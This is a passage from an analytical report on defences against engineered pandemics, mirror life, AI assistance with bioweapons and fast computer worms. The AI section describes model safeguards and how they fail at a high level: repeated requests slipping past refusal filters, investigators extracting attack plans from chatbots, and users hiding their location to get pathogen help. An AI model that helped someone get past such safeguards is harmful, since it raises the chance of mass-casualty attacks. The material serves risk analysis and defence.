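Delay only buys time to build defences, and Esvelt wants defences that work against a disease nobody has seen before. His estimates from 2022 were:

| Defence | Coverage needed | Cost | Speed | Evidence |
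|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted sequencing | Major airports, or all 328 US ports of entry for a full national system | Tens of millions of dollars a year for a basic global network; under $1 billion for the US system | Daily samples | Works on sewage, but had never found a new pandemic before doctors did |
| Respirators | Essential workers, 10% to 14% of the population | Less than $300 per person | Delivery within days of a warning | Good filters exist, but no design suited to long use by untrained people |
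| Far-ultraviolet light | Most shared indoor space | $10,000 to $20,000 per 100 square metres a year | Immediate, once installed | Kills germs in laboratories; no trial of its effect on infections in people |

Ordinary tests look for a particular virus, so they only work if someone already knows about it. Untargeted sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample of wastewater or air. Software then looks for any sequence whose share keeps growing exponentially, especially at several sites at once. This should work for any spreading pathogen, including one like HIV that causes no obvious illness for years and could infect most of humanity before doctors noticed.

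How much warning a surveillance system gives depends on its sensitivity. Suppose a system detects a pathogen once 1% of a city of five million people have caught it. If infections start with one person and double every three days, detection takes 47 days. A system ten times as sensitive would detect the pathogen on day 37, with a tenth as many cases, but might require ten times as much sequencing. Slow laboratories can easily undo most of that gain, since cases grow fivefold if a week passes between taking a sample and reading the result.

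Researchers have made progress on the method. SecureBio lists a study of the sensitivity of wastewater sequencing, published in *The Lancet Microbe* in October 2025, and a February 2026 preprint on searching aircraft wastewater for emerging viruses. It turned its research project, the Nucleic Acid Observatory, into a detection division in March 2026. Methods for analysing the data are still unfinished. *GCBR Organization Updates* (2026), a newsletter on catastrophic biological risks, reported that the non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity asked in mid-2026 for proposals on detecting unknown pathogens, including new computational methods. The Pandora Report's *25 Years After 9/11* (2026) reported that the US Department of Homeland Security offered almost $1 million in prizes for algorithms that recognise biological threats in environmental data, with entries due in October.

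These are projects and prizes, and no country yet has the daily, nationwide system that Esvelt described. Harvard's Belfer Center observes that health systems still often identify threats after they have begun to spread. Even with a working system, officials would find it difficult to decide whether to act when a genetic sequence was becoming more common, perhaps before anyone was seriously ill, because many harmless viruses also become more common for part of each year. In early 2020 governments hesitated for weeks even though patients were already filling hospitals in Wuhan.

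### Respirators and clean air

The respirators in Esvelt's plan are meant to keep power, water and food supplies running by protecting the people who work in these services. If those workers stay at home because they fear for their lives, the shortages could kill more people than the disease. Protecting a tenth of the population would prevent at most a small share of infections, far below the two thirds needed to stop the spread when $R$ is 3.

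Such workers would need something better than a disposable mask. Esvelt proposes a battery-powered respirator that blows filtered air over the nose and mouth, is comfortable all day and protects even someone who wears it badly. By his rough estimate, a person sharing a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to 10,000 infectious units, and a good powered respirator would reduce that to between one and six. Because even this might not be enough protection in the worst conditions, he suggests adding germicidal light inside the device.

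Equipping a seventh of the US population at $300 each would cost about $15 billion, roughly 1% of the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for a missile defence that matches the president's order. Supply may be a harder problem than funding. The Longterm Wiki's page *Blueprint Biosecurity* quotes the organisation's 2024 study, which found that manufacturers could not produce enough high-quality respirators for future pandemics. The study favours reusable models and stockpiles, because factories cannot increase production fast enough to keep up with an epidemic that doubles every few days.

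Unlike respirators and vaccines, air-cleaning equipment works before anyone has noticed an attack. If someone installed it years earlier, the times to notice, decide and act in the timing condition all fall to zero. Better ventilation and filters already provide some of this protection, but they become expensive and noisy at the rates needed to stop a very contagious disease.

Far-ultraviolet light (far-UVC), with wavelengths of about 200 to 230 nanometres, kills viruses and bacteria in the air and on surfaces. The outermost layer of human skin and the film of tears over the eye absorb most of it. Studies in animals and a few volunteers have found little or no harm at high doses, but there are few such studies, and safety bodies have drawn different conclusions. When Esvelt wrote, an American body allowed a daily skin dose of 478 millijoules per square centimetre, while the international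 commission kept its limit at 23 pending more research. Far-UVC lamps also produce some ozone.

Cost was the other obstacle. Lighting all of the roughly 9 billion square metres of commercial floor space in the United States at Esvelt's 2022 prices would have cost $0.9 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year. Lamps have since become cheaper. Esvelt was counting on LEDs, which would first have to become at least 50 times more efficient. He expects employers to pay, because the same lamps should prevent colds and flu, and ordinary infectious diseases cost the US economy roughly $300 billion a year. The lamps would be worth the money if they prevented enough of these illnesses, but nobody had measured how many they prevent.

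In March 2025, Blueprint Biosecurity announced a five-year research programme on lamps that disinfect air. It includes safety studies and what the Longterm Wiki describes as the first large randomised trial, in about 50 real-world settings. Even if the trial succeeded, people would still be infected in homes, buses and bars without lamps. If half of all infections happened in buildings with the lamps and the lamps prevented 80% of those, they would stop 40% of all infections. That would reduce an $R$ of 1.6 to just below 1, but an $R$ of 3 only to 1.8. In the second case, the lamps would slow the epidemic and leave more time to vaccinate people.

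### Reasons to doubt the worst case

A pathogen that kills its hosts quickly has less time to spread, so evolution may favour milder strains. In 1950 the Australian government released a virus to control rabbits, and the first strain killed more than 99% of those it infected. Milder strains took over within a few years, but by then the rabbit population had fallen from an estimated 600 million to about 100 million. Smallpox killed about three in ten of the people it infected and still circulated for centuries. In Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, Esvelt accepts that the speed of evolution towards milder strains is debatable, but says it "would not happen fast enough for humanity's liking". Both examples support him. The trade-off makes some combinations of lethality and spread less likely, but it does not reliably protect the first generation to meet a new disease.

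A better reason for doubt is that attackers cannot test what they have made. Nobody can be sure from laboratory work that a virus will spread among people, and a trial release would be the attack itself. The virus might fail to spread, or too many people might already be immune to something like it. Esvelt agrees that this stops most attackers from inventing a new pandemic, and that it weakens blackmail, because a group could not prove its threat was real. But the protection disappears if legitimate scientists do the testing and publish the results, which is his main argument for delay.

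His estimate that 30,000 people with doctorates have the skills is also open to question, because he infers it mainly from the number of degrees. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed even with a trained virologist in charge. States have the skills but less of a motive. In a 2025 article, Glenn Cross and Seth Carus argue that advances in biotechnology do not automatically lead governments to start new weapons programmes. Their article is summarised in a bibliography by CGSR (2026), a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

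People also protect themselves without waiting for orders. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found from phone data that customer visits to American shops and other businesses fell by about 60% in spring 2020. Legal restrictions explained only seven percentage points of the fall. A deadlier disease would presumably frighten people more, so the unchecked growth in the simple formula is least realistic for the deadliest diseases. But fear also keeps nurses and lorry drivers at home, and it comes too late if a disease spreads for a long time before anyone looks ill.

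Given these doubts, any one attacker is less likely to succeed, and a pandemic that kills most of humanity is much less likely than one on the scale of COVID-19. But they give little reason to expect less damage from a pandemic on that smaller scale, which does not require an exceptional virus.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Esvelt, warned that these defences might all be inadequate against mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same form of each of its main building blocks. For example, DNA is "right-handed" and proteins are made from "left-handed" parts. A mirror bacterium would have every one of these reversed. Evolution cannot produce one from existing life, and nobody has made one.

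*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) examines the risks of bacteria built from mirror images of natural molecules. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to mirror bacteria. Viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect them, and many other predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could therefore persist in soil and water and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. The researchers could not rule out widespread deadly infections in a substantial share of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of them had been sceptical at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves.

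The bacteria would be harder to stop than a human virus, because even if people stopped infecting each other, the bacteria would keep multiplying in the environment and infecting crops, livestock and people. Medicines and resistant crops might protect some places, but Adamala and colleagues do not think anyone could deploy them across the whole living world. Laboratories could engineer a strain to depend on an artificial nutrient, but the strain might evolve out of that dependence, or someone might deliberately remove it.

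The biggest uncertainty is whether immune systems would be so helpless. Computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggest that few existing antibiotics would work. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the evidence on immunity is weaker, partly because some of the sugars the body uses to distinguish itself from invaders already occur in both mirror-image forms across different species. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the centre, thinks scientists could test this in an ordinary laboratory without making anything that would bring mirror life closer. Such tests are worth doing because much of the case for restrictions depends on the answer.

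*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that mirror life could arrive in 10 to 30 years, which leaves time to act. Creating it would require large investments and major advances, so it is currently far beyond a single actor. The people governments need to restrain are scientists with budgets and reputations, so rules and funding decisions can influence them.

So far, the decisions have been voluntary or advisory. Several American funders have said they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life. Ireland writes that the scientists behind the warning do not believe anyone is now pursuing it. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but none was in place in February 2026. *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for governments to agree clear "red lines" well before the technology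 is feasible. In a joint statement in 2026, two non-governmental organisations, the American Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, said that nobody should ever create mirror organisms.

Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that all protection has to come before the first mirror organism exists, and that there may be few reliable signs that someone is close to creating one. They want the United States to commit publicly to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects a rival of doing so, and to work with China first. They advise against secrecy because the materials and skills are already spread around the world and hidden research would make rivals suspect a weapon.

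Researchers still disagree about which work to prohibit. Mirror molecules cannot reproduce and could make longer-lasting medicines, so drug developers want to keep them available. Adamala and colleagues would allow that work but prohibit making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins. Fady would also prohibit some of the intermediate steps, which others in the field want to keep for manufacturing drugs.

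## AI assistance with biology and the barriers before an attack

Defenders may have only weeks to stop a contagious pathogen once someone releases it, but making one normally takes months or years of preparation. Safeguards that work during this preparation therefore have far more time to prevent an attack. AI models could shorten the preparation or let people with less training complete it. Uplift is how much a tool such as an AI model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task.

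### How the barriers multiply

Someone planning a biological attack has to get past five barriers. They must want to cause mass harm badly enough to try, know what to do, have the practical skill to do it, obtain the materials, and finish before anyone notices and stops them. As with the obstacles that Aum Shinrikyo faced, the chances multiply:

$$P(\text{attack}) = p_{\text{intent}} \times p_{\text{knowledge}} \times p_{\text{skill}} \times p_{\text{materials}} \times p_{\text{undetected}}$$

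Each factor is the chance that someone who has passed the earlier barriers also passes the next one, so the formula holds even if the barriers are related. Measuring each factor in the general population and multiplying the results would be a mistake, because the same few people often have the knowledge, the skill and access to the materials.

Suppose 1,000 people in the world want to cause mass death. The invented figures below show how many of them would get past each barrier in a year.

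| Barrier | Chance of passing without the tool | People left | Chance of passing with the tool | People left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 10% | 100 | 20% | 200 |
| Knowledge | 10% | 10 | 50% | 100 |
| Practical skill | 5% | 0.5 | 10% | 10 |
| Materials | 10% | 0.05 | 10% | 1 |
| Undetected work | 20% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.3 |

With the tool, someone succeeds about every three years instead of about once a century. No barrier becomes more than five times easier to pass, but the changes multiply to a factor of 30 (2 × 5 × 2 × 1 × 1.5). Intent changes too, because people seldom start a task they think is hopeless, and more may try once it looks feasible.

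Governments could offset the tool's effect by restricting access to materials, which the tool does not help people obtain in this example. Cutting the share of people who can obtain them from 10% to a third of 1% would return the rate to one success a century.

A trained insider has already overcome most of the barriers to an attack. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the sender already had the knowledge, the skill and the spores, and an AI model could have added very little. AI assistance matters most for people who have the motive but lack almost everything else.

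### Tests of knowledge

AI models have done extremely well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. The best-known, the Virology Capabilities Test, was released in April 2025 and has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment, many with photographs. Its writers chose problems whose answers are hard to find online. Each question has several statements, and test-takers must pick out every correct one. Virologists with internet access got about 22% right on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model, released the same month, got about 44% and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outperformed 94% of the experts. Newer models also beat experts on tests of this kind (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026, in *Biosecurity Strategy*, cite SecureBio's pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra).

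These scores measure how well a model answers an examiner's well-posed questions. A novice may not know which question to ask, or may not recognise a wrong answer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested how much models help novices with biology work done entirely on a computer. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific training and some programming experience did longer coding tasks. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices did not get everything the models could offer.

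Earlier studies asked people to plan an attack on paper. In 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, found no significant difference between plans written with and without the chatbots of the time. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 people the same year and found a small improvement that could have been chance. But by May 2025, Anthropic had run a trial in which people who used its Claude Opus 4 model without safeguards scored about 2.5 times as high on a plan for acquiring a weapon as people who had only the internet.

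### A trial in a real laboratory

Plans and test answers leave out the manual work that Aum Shinrikyo failed at. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of whether AI models help people do this work. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone worked alone on five harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. They received no protocols or instructions on which supplies to use, so the trial tested knowledge and practical skill together.

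The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

This is reassuring, but nine successes are too few to support a firm conclusion. The data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Even if the models had doubled a success rate of 6.6%, a trial of this size would probably have failed to detect the increase.

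Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, compared with 55% of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that the models multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.3, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.35.

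That estimate can replace the table's invented figures for knowledge and skill, under which the tool made the two barriers together ten times easier to pass. With a factor of 1.32 instead of ten, and the other changes as before, the total rise is fourfold and someone succeeds every 25 years, or every 14 years at the top of the estimate's range. The trial does not support a tenfold jump from models of mid-2025, but it is consistent with a smaller effect that multiplies with changes at the other barriers.

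The participants' experience helps to explain the gap between test scores and laboratory results. Participants with access to the models sent them 23 prompts a day on average, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often gave wrong answers on another task, when asked to analyse genetic sequences and recommend supplies. By the end, people who had used the models found them less helpful than they had in the second week, while people without access had become more convinced that the models would have been useful.

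Unlike the trial's participants, a real attacker would have to obtain a laboratory and materials and hide the work. But an attacker could also spend years on it, recruit a partner and be much more motivated to finish. Working faster would also help an attacker by leaving less time in which a colleague, a supplier or the police might notice.

### What newer models change

The models in the laboratory trial are more than a year old. Newer ones can do parts of the research themselves instead of only answering a novice's questions. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes the company's warning that, without robust safety measures, such abilities "could enable bad actors to perform dangerous research". Anthropic does not offer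 protein design or other research biology in the general version of its most capable model.

General-purpose models can also operate biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data. Researchers have used one such tool to generate a substantially new virus, though it infects bacteria and not people. When a general-purpose model operates the tool, the person giving the instructions may no longer need to understand the software. That removes some of the difficulty the novices had with sequence analysis in 2025, but somebody still has to do the physical work.

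Steph Guerra, who led a RAND study of AI-enabled biological attacks in August 2026, told Axios that AI abilities in biology were advancing very fast and that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". That summer, *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, added AI to its technology priorities, both because of the threat it poses and because it could help with detection and medicines.

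Some experts think this debate focuses too much on extreme cases. Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, argue that nightmare scenarios have come to dominate policy on unconventional weapons. The laboratory trial and Aum's failures support their view for novices using older models. But one successful attack would do so much damage that even a small change in its probability matters.

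GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses past cases, expert estimates and forecasting methods to quantify such a change. In its scenario, AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science graduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, or from 1.5% to almost 10% over ten years. The report estimates that this increase would mean 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

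The novices in the 2025 trial did not show a ten-point rise, so the scenario was still hypothetical for those models. The starting figure of 0.15% is very uncertain because nobody has ever caused such an epidemic. The calculation is most useful for showing that a modest rise in capability would cost enough to justify expensive safeguards.

### What each safeguard covers

In 2025, the main American AI developers started to treat their models' ability to help with biology as a reason for stronger safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the tier it reserves for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI applied its "High capability" tier to ChatGPT Agent in July and then to GPT-5 Thinking. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning for chemical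 and biological risk under the company's framework. The companies acted because their tests could no longer rule out that the models were dangerous, although none had proof that they were.

In these tiers, developers train the model to refuse harmful requests. They also add classifiers, which are separate programs that check users' questions and the model's answers and block those that look dangerous. ASL-3 also requires stronger security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who stole them could run the model without any classifier.

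Classifiers and refusals still fail sometimes. Meta claimed that its Muse Spark model refused 98% of bioweapons requests, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026). If each request had an independent 2% chance of getting through, someone who tried 50 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. One answer is far from a complete method, and a company can close the account of someone who keeps asking. How much a high refusal rate helps therefore depends on whether anyone monitors for repeated attempts.

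In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks, including bombings and strikes on the electricity grid. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, treats this as evidence that governments have been slow to see the danger. The investigators mostly tested ordinary safeguards. The ASL-3 measures are aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the finding does not show that these measures fail, but it is a reason for outsiders to test them in the same way.

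Filtering the training data instead keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model in the first place. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed material useful for biological threats from a body of text and trained language models on the rest. The models did no worse on unrelated subjects, and they resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing material afterwards. But they could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it. The models were also small, and a more capable one might work out some of what the filter had removed.

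Customer checks restrict a model's strongest abilities to people with a legitimate use for them. Some developers now offer certain biological features only to vetted organisations. But users can lie about who or where they are. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had found five cases of people hiding their country while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Nobody knows how many other cases Anthropic missed.

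All these checks hinder honest scientists, who ask many of the same questions an attacker would, so a stricter filter delays vaccine research as well as weapons development.

| Safeguard | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | One company's hosted model | Other companies' models and any copy of the weights |
| Filtered training data | Every copy of one model | Information from the user, and models trained without the filter |
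| Customer checks | Advanced features of one service | Approved insiders and people with a false identity |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Orders placed with companies that screen | Companies that do not screen, and threats the software fails to recognise |

### Why a company's safeguard is local

An attacker can choose among models. If $U_i$ is the uplift that a person can get from model $i$ after its safeguards have done their work, the uplift available to that person is

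$$U = \max_i U_i$$

Suppose the best hosted model would triple an attacker's chance of success without safeguards but barely change it with them. If a weaker model without safeguards doubles that chance, the company's safeguards have reduced the available uplift from a factor of three to a factor of two. Better classifiers on the hosted model cannot reduce it further, because the attacker can still use the weaker model.

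Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are the main reason such alternatives exist. Users can remove the models' built-in safeguards, and developers cannot monitor how people use their copies or withdraw a model later. The best open-weight models have trailed the leading hosted ones by months, so a safeguard on a hosted model mainly delays misuse.

While only three or four companies have a dangerous capability, protecting their models comes close to upstream control, because there are few points to cover. Once other suppliers catch up, the same safeguards become local, even if they have not changed.

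Biological design tools are further from full coverage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study that found high potential for misuse in 23% of the best-performing tools, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another study found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 tools. Academic groups make many of these tools and publish them so that other scientists can use and check them. If only one developer added a filter, it would give little protection while close substitutes remained free to download.

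### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone wrong and work out how it could have happened. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published on 15 October 2026, applies the method to attacks with biological, chemical or computer weapons. Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock, Antonia Juelich and their co-authors study how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to the first such attack. They end with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions.

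Casper explained the reasoning to Pazzanese (2026) in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* A major event is one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds that some AI laws also use. He thinks the likely kinds of harm are fairly easy to predict, since developers and government institutes already concentrate on biology, chemistry and computer security. He also expects the attacker to have used either an open-weight model or a hosted model with poor safeguards.

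The last of these expectations follows naturally from the attacker's freedom to choose, but it will be hard to test unless someone defines "poor safeguards" beforehand, because almost anyone would call a hosted model's safeguards poor after a successful attack with it. A successful attack with a model that outside testers had already rated among the best protected would be clear evidence against the expectation.

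The threshold is low compared with the catastrophes in most discussions of biological risk. The Tokyo subway attack would have met it, but the anthrax letters caused too few casualties. Casper and colleagues hope to help prevent a first attack, or at least to prepare a better-informed discussion so that governments can prevent a second.

### Screening orders for DNA

An attacker who gets knowledge from an AI model, open or closed, still needs materials. Many laboratories order custom-made DNA from specialist companies. Under DNA-synthesis screening, these companies check what a customer has ordered and who the customer is before they send it. Because screening acts on a physical product, it works the same way whichever AI model the customer used. It is a form of upstream control, and it has to cover far fewer suppliers than there are people who can download a model.

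Most screening software compares an order with a list of known dangerous sequences. AI design tools weaken this method because they can propose sequences that differ from everything on the list. In 2025, researchers showed that when open-source tools designed variants of known proteins, existing software did not reliably catch some of them. The researchers then helped improve the software. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that fixed lists will not be enough if novel organisms become easy to design. It says this was well beyond the best AI systems of the time but might be closer than it seemed. That warning looks reasonable now that AI has been used to design a virus that infects bacteria.

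*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) suggests that suppliers strengthen screening by checking both the sequence a customer orders and the records that design software keeps of how the customer produced it. An honest laboratory could provide such records easily. The check would do little about software that keeps no records, unless suppliers refused orders without them.

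The law on screening is much weaker than the case for it. In the United States, screening has depended on voluntary practice and on conditions attached to research money. A 2024 federal framework required researchers with government funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 again called for the funding condition. But such a condition does not bind someone who pays with their own money, as a lone attacker probably would. A bill introduced in the Senate in early 2026 would instead require the suppliers to screen.

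Other governments have the same gap. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. A supplier in a country without rules would have a commercial reason to skip screening, which costs money and delays orders. An attacker who knew about the screening would buy from a supplier that didn't do it, so screening 80% of the market would stop fewer than 80% of attackers.

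### Nine layers for different attackers

In an August 2026 report, RAND's analysts recommend combining nine safeguards because each leaves gaps. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises the report in detail. The safeguards aim to control access to dangerous information, keep materials from attackers, detect signs of misuse, and deter people from trying. The report covers only events about ten times as bad as COVID-19 or worse. By the WHO's estimate for COVID-19, that minimum would be about 150 million deaths, three million times the Belfer Center's threshold. Defences that work well at one of these scales could work badly at the other.

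RAND's team sorted attackers into six profiles, from an individual or small group with few resources to a state whose AI and biological research nearly match America's. The best defence differs sharply between these extremes. A lone attacker with little training needs outside help to get past almost every barrier, so refusals by AI models, restricted data and DNA screening may be enough to stop the attempt, though the threat of punishment may not be.

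A state programme has its own scientists, laboratories and suppliers, and may have its own AI models, so foreign companies can do little to block it by refusing to answer questions or fill orders. But the threat of retaliation works better on a government, if others could trace the attack to it. Good public health preparation also helps deter an attack by making it less likely to achieve anything.

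A rich group with an apocalyptic aim, such as Aum Shinrikyo, is harder to deal with than either, because it can buy its way past some barriers and may not fear retaliation. But Aum's reaction to the threat of a police raid suggests such a group may be easier to frighten than its beliefs imply.

RAND's analysts also want AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies to pool their warning signs. Suppose each of the three flags half of all attackers and 1% of a million honest biologists. Anyone acting on a single organisation's flags would have to investigate 10,000 innocent people. Investigators who acted only when at least two organisations had flagged the same person would still find half of the attackers, but would have only about 300 innocent people to check. This assumes that the flags are independent, but a virologist who asks an AI model about dangerous viruses is also likely to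 order viral DNA, so many of the same honest scientists would appear on both lists. Pooling the data would also give the authorities a detailed view of legitimate research, which scientists and companies may be reluctant to allow.

The plan's weakest point is that several of its nine defences lose much of their value if the United States adopts them alone, since suppliers and AI developers in other countries could still serve an attacker. The most difficult defences would take more than four years to build. Developers replaced the models tested in the 2025 laboratory trial before Hong and colleagues could publish the results.

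## Computer worms that spread faster than people can react

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. Each infected computer can infect others, so one person can start an outbreak that reaches machines all over the world. Worms have mostly caused losses of money and working time rather than deaths. But they are the best-measured case of an attack spreading faster than people can respond, because researchers who watch unused internet addresses can count a worm's attempts to spread almost second by second.

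### One student in 1988

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which the Second Circuit upheld his conviction, he wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security and meant the worm to spread widely without disrupting anyone's work. He underestimated how often it would reach machines that already had a copy. The copies piled up, and many computers slowed down or crashed.

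The first reports came at 9 pm, and by early morning the worm had infected thousands of computers, according to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by US government auditors. The internet then had about 60,000 computers. Newspapers reported 6,000 infected computers, an estimate based on the share infected at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A Harvard researcher who surveyed users across the network thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate.

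Morris and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but it arrived too late because the worm had clogged the network. Many sites disconnected their computers, which protected them but cut them off from news about repairs. University experts had cleared most sites by the evening of 4 November, two days after the release.

A court sentenced Morris to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The threat of punishment does little to deter someone who does not expect to do any damage. The worm destroyed no files, but experts told GAO that with a few changes it could have erased files or altered them undetected for weeks.

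### Slammer's first ten minutes

Defenders had a few minutes to respond to the Slammer worm, compared with two days for the Morris worm. Slammer appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003, and infected more than 90% of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) calculated this in *Inside the Slammer Worm* from traffic reaching monitored addresses. They counted 74,856 infected machines in the first half hour and believe the true number was higher.

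Slammer's copies sent out so much traffic that they overloaded networks, though the worm carried no instructions to damage anything. Airlines cancelled flights, some of Bank of America's cash machines failed, and emergency call staff in Bellevue, Washington, could not use their data-entry terminals. The worm attacked a flaw in Microsoft's database software, for which Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, in July 2002.

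The number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, according to an earlier report by the same team, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). Infections from Code Red, a worm that infected about 360,000 machines in July 2001, had doubled every 37 minutes.

No worm can keep doubling for long. Each copy of Slammer tried internet addresses at random, and as the outbreak grew, more of the vulnerable machines it found already had the worm. If $i$ is the share of vulnerable machines that are infected, and $\beta$ is the rate at which one infected machine finds new victims at the start, then

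$$\frac{di}{dt} = \beta\, i\,(1-i)$$

The factor $1-i$ is the share still left to infect. It is close to 1 at first, so growth is exponential, and it falls towards zero as the worm runs out of victims. The result is an S-shaped logistic curve:

$$i(t) = \frac{e^{\beta (t-T)}}{1+e^{\beta (t-T)}}$$

Here $T$ is the moment when half the vulnerable machines are infected. With a doubling time of 8.5 seconds and one infected machine out of 75,000 at the start, the formula gives 0.2% infected after one minute, 19% after two and 97% after three. To keep infections below 1%, defenders would have had to stop the worm everywhere within about 80 seconds.

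Slammer followed this curve closely at first, then fell behind it because its copies were competing for bandwidth on crowded networks. After about three minutes it peaked at 55 million attempts per second. Because of the congestion, it took up to ten minutes to infect 90% of its targets, instead of the three minutes the formula predicts. No one had planned the congestion or the shortage of new victims as a defence.

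Network staff responded quickly by human standards, and within an hour many sites were blocking the worm's traffic. This relieved the networks, but Slammer had infected almost every machine it could long before then. Slammer was also unusually easy to block, because its traffic was easy to recognise and used a channel that few important services needed. Moore and colleagues point out that if the worm had used the same channel as ordinary web traffic, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm itself.

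Nobody has found out who wrote Slammer. The author borrowed much of the code from a published example and showed "decent, but not remarkable" programming skill, so one person could well have written it. If the worm had stopped sending traffic after ten minutes, identifying the attack might have taken hours or days, and its author could have kept control of tens of thousands of machines for later use.

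### How quickly and how widely to block a worm

*Internet Quarantine*, a 2003 simulation study by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, examined what it would take to contain a worm that was already spreading. It ruled out repairing the vulnerable machines during the outbreak, because most owners had taken 16 days to do so after Code Red appeared. The remaining option was to block the worm's traffic, either by refusing all traffic from machines known to be infected or by filtering out any message that contained the worm. The first method requires an update for every newly infected machine, while the second needs only a single description of the worm.

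In the most favourable simulations, every network took part and learned of the worm at the same moment. Defenders could hold a worm like Code Red to 1% of vulnerable machines for a day only if they blocked each infected machine within 20 minutes of its infection or started filtering within two hours of the first infection. If the worm tried addresses ten times as fast, they had to block each machine within three minutes or start filtering within 18 minutes just to meet a looser target of 10%. At a hundred times Code Red's speed, even filtering had to start within two minutes.

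Slammer was close to that last case. It had about a fifth as many vulnerable machines to find as Code Red, but each copy tried about 4,000 addresses per second, compared with ten for the simulated Code Red. Together, these differences made it spread about 80 times as fast. Defenders would have had about two minutes to notice the worm, describe it and send the description to every network in the world, which only an automatic system could have done.

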